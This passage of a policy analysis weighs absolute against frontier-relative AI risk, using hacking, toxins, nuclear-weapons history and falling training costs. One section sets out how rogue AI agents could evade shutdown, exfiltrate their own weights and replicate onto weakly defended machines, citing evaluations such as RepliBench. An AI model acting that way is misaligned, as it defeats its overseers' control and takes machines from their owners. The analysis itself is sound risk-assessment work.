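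Their own examples differ in how strongly they support restrictions. They see only a limited role for restricting language models to prevent targeted phishing, in which a fraudster writes a message that seems to come from someone the victim trusts. Such a message can look much like legitimate marketing, and email filters offer another chance to stop it. The case for restrictions is stronger for toxins. In 2021 two researchers set a drug-discovery program to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours it had listed more than 40,000, including some it predicted would be deadlier than known chemical weapons. The program ran on a 2015 laptop, so no rule about frontier models would have covered it.

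However, an attacker with a list of molecules still has to turn it into a weapon. Anderljung and Hazell think that measures outside AI, such as screening orders for chemical synthesis, probably matter even more here than restrictions on the software. These measures raise *T* because an attacker needs more skill or help to get around them, so the absolute threshold is fixed only while the other obstacles stay the same.

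### An agent that copies itself

An AI agent could also be the attacker, whether or not a person launched it. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, uses the term "rogue replication" for AI systems that can evade shutdown and can acquire and keep the resources they need to operate independently of humans. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree on what level or combination of capabilities loss of control would require.

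There are good reasons to think a dangerous agent would have to be near the frontier. In its November 2025 evaluation of an OpenAI coding model, METR reasoned that an agent hiding from police and fraud-prevention teams would have to carry out much more complex operations reliably. It also observed that agents generally did worse in messy real situations than in tests. The evaluation's capability figures are long out of date, but the reasoning still applies. The required level of ability depends on how good the police and fraud teams are, so although it looks like an absolute threshold in METR's evaluation, it should rise if these defenders adopt better AI.

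The agent's opponents would also have most of the chips and the strongest models. If it tried to earn money by selling its work, it would compete with better agents. If it stole computing time instead, it would face security tools built with frontier AI, at least where someone had installed them.

But an agent can survive without beating the best defenders. Suppose its capability is 80, and the machines it could use are split evenly between those with defences at 100 and those with defences at 60. It can't break into the first group, but it can survive on the second. The number of copies grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one other before someone shuts it down. That depends on how many weakly defended machines there are and how quickly people clean them up. More capable frontier AI changes neither unless defenders use it.

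Publishing a model's weights removes one of the obstacles to self-replication. RepliBench, a set of tests that Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides self-replication into obtaining resources, getting the weights out, copying them onto new machines and staying there. An agent built on an open-weight model can download its own weights. Smaller models also run on cheaper hardware, so a weak agent may be able to run on more machines than a strong one.

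*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) found that small open-weight models could copy themselves onto weakly defended test machines. Those machines lacked the layers of protection that real ones would have, and few servers on the internet have suitable chips. The researchers think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are suitable, reachable and vulnerable.

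An agent that can survive on neglected machines is still far from being able to cause a catastrophe. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) suggests that it might get there because capability scales with compute, so an agent that gains resources becomes more capable and can gain more. If that is right, it could start well below the frontier. But extra chips only let an agent run more copies and work on a problem for longer. To get a better underlying model, it would have to train or find one, and defenders may be improving in the meantime. It seems likely that an agent could survive at a fairly low absolute level of capability, while the damage it could do would depend more on how it compared with its opponents.

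This assumes that defenders can trust their own AI. Pilz and colleagues point out that advanced models could be hard to use for defence if they are hard to control, in which case a higher frontier would not raise *D*. A leading developer might recognise that a model was uncontrollable and refuse to deploy it, but falling costs would eventually let someone else build a similar one. For a model that nobody can control, the danger depends on the absolute level of capability, and reaching that level first gives no protection.

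### Which facts would favour each view

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions how useful it is to ask which side the balance favours, since the goal is to push it towards defence either way. But the answer matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to let a capability spread. The answer can also change. If hospitals and power companies started installing security fixes within days, for example, the view that the danger of hacking depends on a lead over defenders would fit them much better than it does now.

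| | Facts that would favour the absolute view | Facts that would favour the relative view |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Operators of essential services leave serious flaws open for longer than the lag. New software adds flaws faster than defenders can fix them. | Defenders find most serious flaws before attackers do and install the fixes within the lag. Both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws. |
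| Biology | A weak or specialised model can supply the help that an attacker lacks. Better AI does little to speed up the production and delivery of treatments. | Defenders can use better AI to detect and contain an outbreak before it causes mass casualties. Protection that works against many pathogens is already in place. |
| Self-copying agent | Weakly defended machines with suitable chips are common, and copies spread faster than people can remove them. A large number of weak copies can do catastrophic damage. | Suitable machines are scarce or well defended. Serious damage requires beating defenders who have stronger AI that they can control. |

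## What do first-generation nuclear weapons show?

Nuclear weapons fit the absolute view almost perfectly. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945 exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons (15 kilotons) of TNT and killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of the year. Less than nine years later, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. It released 15 megatons, a thousand times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Its planners had expected 6 megatons, so even the people at the frontier did not fully understand what they had built.

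By then the 1945 bomb was far behind the frontier, but it was as dangerous to a city as ever, and still enough for anyone who wanted to destroy one. A thousandfold increase in energy made the new bomb less than a thousand times as destructive, because the radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the energy released. The radius becomes ten times as large and the area a hundred times as large, and for most cities much of that extra area is countryside.

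A hydrogen bomb cannot shield a city from an older, smaller bomb either. It lets a government threaten retaliation, which may deter another government with cities of its own to lose, but that threat is little use against a group that nobody can find.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the early 1960s, American analysts spoke of the "Nth country", meaning whichever state would get the bomb next. In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to learn how hard it would be for such a country to design a bomb without access to secrets.

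Livermore gave the job to two physicists who were just finishing their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of them had worked on weapons. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) lists their fields as radioactive decay, solid-state physics and liquid helium, and says they arrived knowing little even about reactors.

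The physicists had to produce a credible design for a bomb with a "militarily significant" yield, such that a small stock would noticeably affect a small nation's foreign relations. The organisers did not include the problems of making the nuclear material or manufacturing the weapon. The physicists could use only the open literature. Laboratory staff would run calculations and experiments for them, but only with publicly available methods, and would never volunteer information. All communication with the supervising committee had to be in writing, since even a facial expression could give something away.

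The group had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and submitted its final report in December 1966. The work took about three person-years, nearly half of it spent on the write-up. The physicists had chosen the harder of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because it was the more interesting problem, and said that the simpler one would have taken much less time. In April 1967 the laboratory gave them the results of a hypothetical test of their bomb, which apparently showed that it would have worked.

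It is uncertain whether the bomb would have worked as intended. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government records, reproduces a State Department notice calling the design "workable". Dobson recalled decades later that James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the reports, had told the group it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of Hiroshima. The historian Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, was unconvinced. Government reviewers had blacked out most of the laboratory's assessment, but in the readable parts the laboratory reported that its own calculations differed from two of the physicists' numbers and that their confidence in the yield seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein guessed that the yield would have been a few kilotons at most.

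The records released since then weaken part of this criticism. Wellerstein had found no sign in the summary report that anyone except the physicists expected the design to work, but Frank told government audiences that the experiment had succeeded. The reviewers have still not released the calculations, though, so outsiders cannot check the yield. The exact yield may not matter much for this report's question because, as Wellerstein points out, even an explosion of less than a kiloton could satisfy a terrorist if the bomb were in the right place.

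The experiment does not show that anybody could do this. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists would have succeeded, because Livermore chose its recruits strictly and these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They could also use the laboratory's computers. But any later group would share two of their advantages over the scientists of the wartime bomb project. They knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they could read two decades of published work on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics.

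### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa built six gun-type bombs, the simpler of the two types used in 1945, and part of a seventh. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* gives each an estimated yield of 10 to 18 kilotons, roughly that of the Hiroshima bomb. Stumpf (1995), who headed the country's Atomic Energy Corporation, put the cost of the whole programme at less than 680 million rand over ten years, or about $200 million at the time. He had a reputation to protect and may have understated the cost, but many governments could have afforded even several times as much.

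Making the uranium was the slow part of South Africa's programme. Construction of a pilot enrichment plant began in 1971, but it delivered its first highly enriched uranium only in January 1978. Engineers had finished a full-scale device in 1977, but the plant had not made enough uranium for a suitable core, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CNS Resources on South Africa’s Nuclear Weapons Program*. An accident halted the plant in August 1979, and it delivered no more highly enriched uranium until July 1981. From late 1982 the programme completed less than one bomb a year, matching the plant's output. Stumpf concluded that the technology was "not in itself an insurmountable barrier" for a reasonably advanced industrial country.

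South Africa first put a highly enriched uranium core in a nuclear device in November 1979, 34 years after the United States built the first nuclear weapons. Many supporters of controlling only the most advanced AI would be content with a lag of one or two years. Yet the South African government thought that even these old-fashioned weapons could change how great powers treated it. It planned to keep them secret at first. If an enemy threatened its territory, it would privately tell a power such as the United States about them, and if nobody intervened, it would announce them or conduct an underground test.

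According to Stumpf, the government never intended to use the bombs in battle because it expected massive international retaliation. A lead in weapons can therefore make a government less likely to use an old bomb, but it doesn't reduce the damage if the government does use one.

### Why so few states have the bomb

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than President Kennedy feared. On 21 March 1963, when there were four, he told reporters he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Later in the same news conference, he said there might be 15, 20 or even 25 during the 1970s (Gard 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*).

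Fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear chain reaction, is a larger obstacle to building a bomb than knowing how to design one. In the 1960s, three newcomers got far on a design with three person-years of work. According to an appendix to Livermore's summary report, plutonium production would be an Nth country's main expense. A typical estimate was $60 million, in the money of the time, for the reactor and processing plants. Running them would cost about $10 million more a year, including wages for several hundred people. The National Security Archive still describes access to fissile material as the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

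Governments built their controls around that barrier. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to seek them and accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy. IAEA inspectors keep accounts of nuclear material, watch the places that hold it, and look for signs that someone has diverted it.

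Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state that has promised not to build nuclear weapons may not build even a 1945 design, and inspectors count its uranium the same way regardless of how advanced a bomb it could be used in. A nuclear version of frontier-only control would have banned weapons with yields near the 15 megatons of the Castle Bravo test, but allowed anyone to build 15-kiloton weapons, including bombs like the six South Africa made.

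Access to fissile material only partly explains which countries built nuclear weapons, though. Many countries that could have built a bomb relied on an ally's weapons or decided they were better off without their own. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined but later announced its withdrawal. South Africa, which joined only after dismantling its bombs, had its own uranium and had developed its own enrichment process, so foreign suppliers could not simply cut off its supply. In 1976 the United States stopped supplying fuel for a South African research reactor, although the reactor was already under IAEA safeguards. Stumpf argues that this and other American penalties pushed South Africa towards the bomb and lost the United States what little influence it had.

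South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons after the military threat on its borders had eased and its government had begun to reform, changes that inspectors could not have brought about. But even imperfect controls on material can help by making a weapons programme slower, more expensive and easier to notice, which leaves more time for politics to change.

### "Easy nukes"

It was lucky that nuclear weapons require rare material. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world of "easy nukes", where anyone can release the energy of the atom with a piece of metal, some glass and a battery. Before scientists worked out the physics, they could not have been sure that this was impossible.

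Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably have been devastated, meaning harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. Among billions of people, a few would want to cause mass destruction even if they died doing it. Governments could not watch everyone closely enough to stop them, and could hardly ban metal, glass and batteries. Bostrom thinks only far more powerful policing and global governance could prevent this, and these would bring serious dangers of their own.

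The risk of a nuclear attack depends heavily on how many people have access to a weapon. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of nine governments has a 1% chance of using a nuclear weapon in a given year. On average, one of them would do so about every 11 years. Now suppose that 100 million people can make a bomb, and that each is 100,000 times less likely to use one than a government is. There would then be an average of ten attacks a year. Improving American or Russian hydrogen bombs would not change any of these figures, except perhaps by deterring the governments.

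The world has been safer because building a bomb takes fissile material as well as a design. An AI model that could explain bomb design perfectly would solve a problem that three newcomers had largely solved by 1966, but an attacker would still need the fissile material, which is harder to get. Other kinds of attack may have no comparable second obstacle. A hacker needs little besides a computer and a connection. Someone making a pathogen still needs a laboratory, biological materials and some practical skill, but these are easier to get than highly enriched uranium. Whether a given level of AI is dangerous therefore depends on what an attacker would still lack after the model had helped.

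### How far the comparison with AI holds

The bomb is only one case, but one is enough to prove that absolute thresholds exist. It does not prove that AI has one, or at what level. Several writers on arms control think nuclear weapons and AI are too different for the comparison to guide policy.

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that nuclear weapons are unique because even the oldest and crudest ones have enormous strategic value. As evidence, they cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, eighty years after Hiroshima. They group AI with aircraft carriers, machine guns and engines, whose value depends on how well they perform. They acknowledge that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting lead.

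If they are right, the relative view describes competition between states fairly well. An army with a two-year-old model may be at a disadvantage against one with the latest. But a technology can become more valuable gradually and still cross a threshold where it makes a particular harm possible. A model's knowledge of biology may improve a little with every release until one version gives a novice the last piece of help needed to cause that harm. Horowitz and Kahn took this danger seriously but wrote that it was still uncertain whether it was real or hypothetical, a question that only tests of actual models can answer.

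It is also harder to find the level at which AI becomes dangerous. Hiroshima showed what a first-generation bomb could do, and governments built the nuclear regime in response. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*) notes that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, has not yet caused mass deaths. Regulators who want to act before it does must estimate the dangerous level from tests and argue over whether their estimate is too low.

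AI is also far more widely useful than nuclear technology. Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI has uses in almost every industry, so restricting AI would mean giving up much more. Klyman and Piliero write that nuclear technology has a clear line between civil and military use, because a power station can operate without bomb-grade uranium. AI has no comparable line, and the drug-discovery program that listed toxic molecules is an example.

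The line between civilian and military nuclear work was never quite that clear. South Africa's pilot plant produced uranium for bombs, fuel for a research reactor and test fuel for a power station. The bomb programme began as research into peaceful nuclear explosions, which officials thought might be useful in construction. Still, inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, while no such measurement separates a model that will design medicines from one that will design poisons. This makes controls on AI more burdensome and less precise, but it does not make a dangerous model any safer.

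The most important difference here is that anyone can copy published model weights, whereas every bomb needs its own fissile material. Klyman and Piliero accept that advanced chips are a finite input, as uranium is, but think that controlling chips can limit only who builds an advanced model, not who gets it after its release. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that even chips are scarce enough to control, and point to large-scale smuggling into China.

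Skills may also spread more easily with AI than with nuclear weapons. Introducing the Nth Country briefing, Frank said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would find understanding much harder to transfer. But someone who downloads an AI model can use it without understanding how it works.

Inspectors could not verify that a model's spread had been undone, as they verified South Africa's disarmament, because they cannot account for every copy of a file. South Africa's uranium was physical and could be accounted for, but the work was still difficult. The IAEA spent 21 months comparing the enrichment plant's records with its declared output, a job that involved more than 270 cylinders of leftover uranium, even though the government had invited inspectors to go almost anywhere.

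For these reasons the critics would rather regulate conduct than try to contain the technology. Klyman and Piliero suggest agreements between states, modelled on the 2015 pledge by the United States and China not to steal intellectual property by hacking. Horowitz and Kahn prefer standards like those for aviation and medicines. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) proposes taxing AI products according to how much they could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, because nobody can monitor a capable open model that runs on its user's own hardware. These measures could influence governments and companies, but they would do much less about a lone user who already has the weights.

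The critics' argument also counts against controlling only the frontier. Horowitz and Kahn observe that if open models close behind the frontier are good enough for most illicit purposes, controlling a small group of leading companies would not limit the harm. So if some fixed level of AI does turn out to be catastrophic, and neither chips nor anything else can be restricted the way uranium is, the situation would be closer to Bostrom's hypothetical in which nuclear weapons are easy to make than to the one the Non-Proliferation Treaty has kept in check.

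## Why does a capability get cheaper once it exists?

The price of an AI capability falls fast. It has no ingredient like the uranium or plutonium that anyone building a 1945-type atomic bomb still has to make. Training a program to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Pilz and colleagues collected these examples and built a simple model of why costs fall and who gains from it.

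### From money to performance

A developer spends i dollars on compute. The chips on sale at the time turn that money into a number of operations, b = f_h(i). The developer's algorithms then turn the operations into performance, p = f_a(b), provided there is enough training data. Together:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something a developer can measure directly, such as how well a model predicts the next word. Capability means what the model can do in the world. A capability may appear abruptly even while performance improves steadily.

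A capability gets cheaper because both chips and algorithms improve. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar bought in AI chips doubled about every two years. Chips that calculate with less precise numbers multiplied that computing power by up to another factor of ten. Algorithms improved faster, at least for image recognition, where the computing power needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months.

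Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys more performance each year. The same improvements cause both effects, so old capabilities can spread while the leaders stay ahead.

### What a $100 million model costs later

Suppose a model costs $100 million to train today. Hardware price-performance doubles every two years, and algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of *a* each year. After *t* years, the same level of performance costs

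$100 million / (2^(*t*/2) × *a*^*t*).

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | $100 million | $11.8 million | $1.4 million | $0.16 million |
| Threefold | $100 million | $23.6 million | $5.6 million | $1.3 million |

Better algorithms account for most of the fall in cost. At the sixfold rate, they cut the cost by a factor of 36 in two years, while better chips only halve it. If chips stopped improving, the cost would still fall to $1.4 million, but about five months later.

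The sum covers the compute for one successful training run but leaves out failed runs and experiments, which are expensive. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that can learn from American laboratories' earlier work, spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

The table also leaves out the cost of people and data. Junior researchers at DeepSeek, another Chinese company, earn roughly $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Twenty of them at $150,000 each would cost $3 million a year, twice the price of the compute after two years in the sixfold case. Good data can cost more than either the researchers or the compute. The full cost of a capability therefore falls more slowly than the prices in the table, and the later columns are the most misleading because by then compute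 is a small part of the total cost.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the follower knows the better methods, and Pilz and colleagues doubt that everyone will. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none of these details for GPT-4 in 2023. Some leading companies also design their own chips, which they can use earlier and more cheaply than their customers.

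### Why the leaders stay ahead, and when they don't

When a small firm can reach the old level of capability for $1.4 million, a leader that still spends $100 million gets 72 times as much for its money as it did two years earlier. Leaders also spend more on each new model. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, about twenty times as much as GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the biggest spenders to discover most new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and everyone else to reach them later.

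Once performance reaches a ceiling, the leaders gain little by spending more. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so there is almost nothing left to improve. The ceiling may also be practical. A voice-controlled device that obeys a short list of commands gets no better when its software learns to recognise rare words. Meanwhile, costs keep falling for everyone else, so they eventually reach the same ceiling.

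Some dangerous abilities may have a practical ceiling too. If a model already gives a novice correct and complete instructions for a known pathogen, a more advanced model can add little for that purpose. A ceiling matters less when the goal is only to beat an opponent. In automated share trading, for example, a slightly faster system can win even if both sides are close to the limit.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

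The cost example depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which nobody knows well. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Most tests of AI are useful for only a year or two before models get nearly everything right, so Ho and colleagues first had to put old and new models on one scale. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Then they assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

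*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability extra compute brings, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. A comparison of models that Meta built in several sizes by the same recipe, in three generations of its Llama series, gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

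That result is sensitive to *k*. If extra compute helps less, more of the improvement must come from better methods. The first two Llama generations imply gains of about fivefold and fourfold a year, but Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. Allowing for this uncertainty, Ho and colleagues give a range from no gain to fiftyfold. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

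Estimates differ partly because they count different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds gains of only about 1.6-fold a year, but it holds the data and model size fixed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds gains of 16- to 60-fold a year. It measures how quickly the least compute used to reach a given capability level fell among models from 2023 to 2025, and it includes training done after pretraining.

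A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the MIRI post objected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result. Their developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less. The objection is fair for measuring how fast the best methods improve. For the spread of dangerous capabilities, though, catching up with wasteful models also matters, since the first model to reach a dangerous level may well be wasteful. But a follower can remove that waste only once, so the highest rates are unlikely to last. At sixtyfold a year, the $100 million model would cost less than $500 after three years, which is hard to believe.

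Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found published estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they use, and trend lines are often based on only a few models. In an earlier study, Ho assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. A critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated rate as much as nine times slower. Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI essay is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

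The uncertainty is less of a problem than it looks for anyone planning around a delay. Under the same assumption about chips, the next table shows how long it takes for the compute for the $100 million model to fall to $1 million.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Source | Time until the compute costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach, with data and model size fixed | 5.6 years |
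| 3-fold | Low end of the range in Barnett | 3.2 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.2 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | High end in MIRI | 1.0 year |

The highest estimated rate of price decline is almost forty times the lowest, but the time needed for a hundredfold fall varies by less than a factor of six. The central estimates put that time at around two years, about as long as many supporters of frontier-only control expect to have.

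Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has better data than any outsider. In December 2026 he wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. If outsiders overestimate the compute used to train recent models, they attribute to compute some improvements that came from better methods. They then underestimate algorithmic progress, unless they overestimated the compute used for earlier models by just as much. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so the leaders' chips remain valuable even when the final training run is modest.

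### Better data, and gains that need scale

A tenfold efficiency gain every year sounds implausible if it comes from new algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model would be about a million times more efficient. Epoch AI points out that the two models' designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large.

Much of the difference probably comes from data. Developers used to train on raw web text, but now they filter it heavily, add text written by other models, and pay specialists to produce examples of the tasks they care about. One supplier, Surge AI, has had revenue of more than $1 billion. This data makes training much cheaper for a follower that can get it, but the savings are much smaller if the follower has to pay for it again.

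The rest may come from a few inventions that help large models more than small ones. The most important is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design it replaced when both used 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations, far beyond the tested range, gives a factor of more than 20,000.

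If this is right, small developers gain less from the same inventions than large ones do, and measured rates of progress partly reflect the leaders' growing budgets. The cost of a given capability would then fall quickly at first, and more slowly once it needed little compute. A well-funded company would benefit from most of the fall, but a lone developer might wait much longer to afford the capability than the tables imply.

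### Copying and distillation

A follower can save more by learning from the leader than by waiting for chips and algorithms to improve. The simplest way is to copy a method. Even without full details, other laboratories have a better idea of where to put their effort once they know that something works. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several laboratories followed within months. DeepSeek's model, R1, took an estimated 4 × 10^24 operations, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1.

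A follower that copies the leader still has to work out which details matter and then carry out its own training run, which may take three months, while the leader keeps improving. The leader can copy too, especially from followers who publish their models.

Distillation is a stronger shortcut because the follower gets the results of the leader's work without having to rediscover the method. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with only 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. The follower saves this compute only because someone else has already trained the teacher. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate, so a follower who uses distillation may do better than the sixfold rate.

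Distilling a model does not take much data. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, are enough to distil R1. At $10 per million tokens, that output would cost $40,000. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens.

Smaller students learn less. DeepSeek distilled R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, into several smaller models:

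| Model | Parameters in use | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Since GPQA offers four answers to each question, guessing would earn about 25%, and the smallest student is not far above that.

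Distillation can save a follower much more compute on a single narrow ability than on general ability. For the models distilled from R1, the saving was several-fold on GPQA but more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can bring a follower close to the leader's general ability with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The larger saving on narrow abilities matters because an attacker may need only one, such as finding flaws in a certain kind of software.

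Leading developers can make distillation harder by keeping their best models to themselves or selling access only to selected customers. Distilled models also tend to do better on well-known tests than in real use, and strong reasoning usually requires additional large-scale training by trial and error. These obstacles slow followers down, but followers keep the data they have already collected.

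### Running a model at home

A lone user does not have to train anything, so only the cost of running a published model matters. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a single high-end gaming graphics card matched the scores of frontier models from a year or less earlier. Those scores came from standard tests, on which small models often look better than they are. The strongest open models take up about a terabyte, far too much for such a card, which holds only a few dozen gigabytes. A user who wants their capability has to rent a server or wait for a smaller model to match them.

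The wait may be short, because running costs fall even faster than training costs. The slowest estimate in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) is that the price of a given level of performance falls ninefold a year. When running costs fall tenfold, a user can run a model ten times as large on the same budget. A developer who trains efficiently also gives a model that size about ten times as much data, so the user benefits from a hundred times as much training compute. These gains continue until the user can afford to run the best model there is.

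### Will small budgets catch up with large ones?

Gundlach and colleagues, who work at MIT, use "meek" for models that people train or run on small budgets, and argue that these will nearly catch up with the best. Their argument rests on diminishing returns. A language model's loss, the measure of how badly it predicts text, falls with training compute *C* roughly as

*L* = *L*₀ + *A* × *C*^(−α),

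where *L*₀ is the part that no model can remove. With α = 0.155, their main value, a developer needs nearly 90 times as much compute to halve the rest.

They compare one developer who always spends $1,000 on a training run with another who starts at $1,000 and multiplies spending by 3.57 every year. Both benefit as chips improve 1.4-fold and algorithms 2.8-fold a year. The difference in loss after *t* years is then

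Δ*L* = *A* × (3.9^*t* × *C*₀)^(−α) − *A* × (14^*t* × *C*₀)^(−α),

where *C*₀ is the compute that $1,000 bought at the start. The difference grows for a little over three years and then shrinks. After ten years, it is less than half its peak, although the big spender now pays about $340 million for a run and the small one still pays $1,000.

In the same calculation, the small developer falls further behind when the gap is measured in years. After ten years, it has reached the level that the big developer passed 4.8 years earlier, and after twenty years the lag is 9.6 years. The difference in loss shrinks only because the leader gains less and less from each additional year of progress.

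The evidence is also thin. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use were rapidly catching up with the best models at any price. Their data on training were inconclusive but, if anything, suggested a constant or growing gap. They are unsure whether the argument holds for models that learn from their own trial and error, because such models can go beyond imitating human text.

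*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, argues that whether small budgets catch up with large ones depends on what is measured. The performance gap always closes if the measure has an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right. If the measure has no limit, the gap generally closes only when the measure grows more slowly than log(log *C*), where *C* is compute. When one developer's compute grows as *a*^*t* and another's as *b*^*t*, their values of log(log *C*) end up differing by a constant, so any measure that grows as fast as log(log *C*) or faster leaves a permanent gap.

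Their example is two programmers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and cares only how often it is right. Since no agent can be right more than 100% of the time, this programmer will eventually see little difference between a cheap model and an expensive one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project and will always get more from the expensive model, because project length has no limit.

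A small developer can match last year's frontier for less money every year and still never be able to afford this year's, because reaching the frontier keeps getting more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each.

Fogelson and colleagues think the harm from some dangerous capabilities has an upper limit of the same kind. Most of the harm may become possible once a model can reliably reproduce a software flaw or guide a novice through the key steps towards a weapon, and better models would add little. There is no obvious limit to how many targets an attacker can hit at once or how well an attack adapts to active defenders, and the richest developers would keep their advantage in those areas.

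In chess, the best programs keep improving, and a program with more compute will usually beat one with less. But any cheap smartphone can now beat the human world champion, and will still be able to however strong the best programs become. Leading AI developers can delay a similar spread of AI capabilities by keeping their methods secret. Fogelson and colleagues find that secrecy doesn't prevent this spread as long as some progress in chips and algorithms still reaches everyone.

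## How far do open-weight models trail the frontier?

The best open-weight models are three to ten months behind the best closed ones, according to recent estimates. Even ten months is less than the one to two years that many supporters of frontier-only control expect to have.

### How to measure a lag

An open model's lag is the time between its release and that of the first closed model that scored at least as high. Raschka measures this lag with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier.

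After an open-weight model is released, the lag behind the frontier grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. By 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although the model had not changed. Some analysts report the lag at release and others the lag on the day they publish, so two figures for the same model can differ by months.

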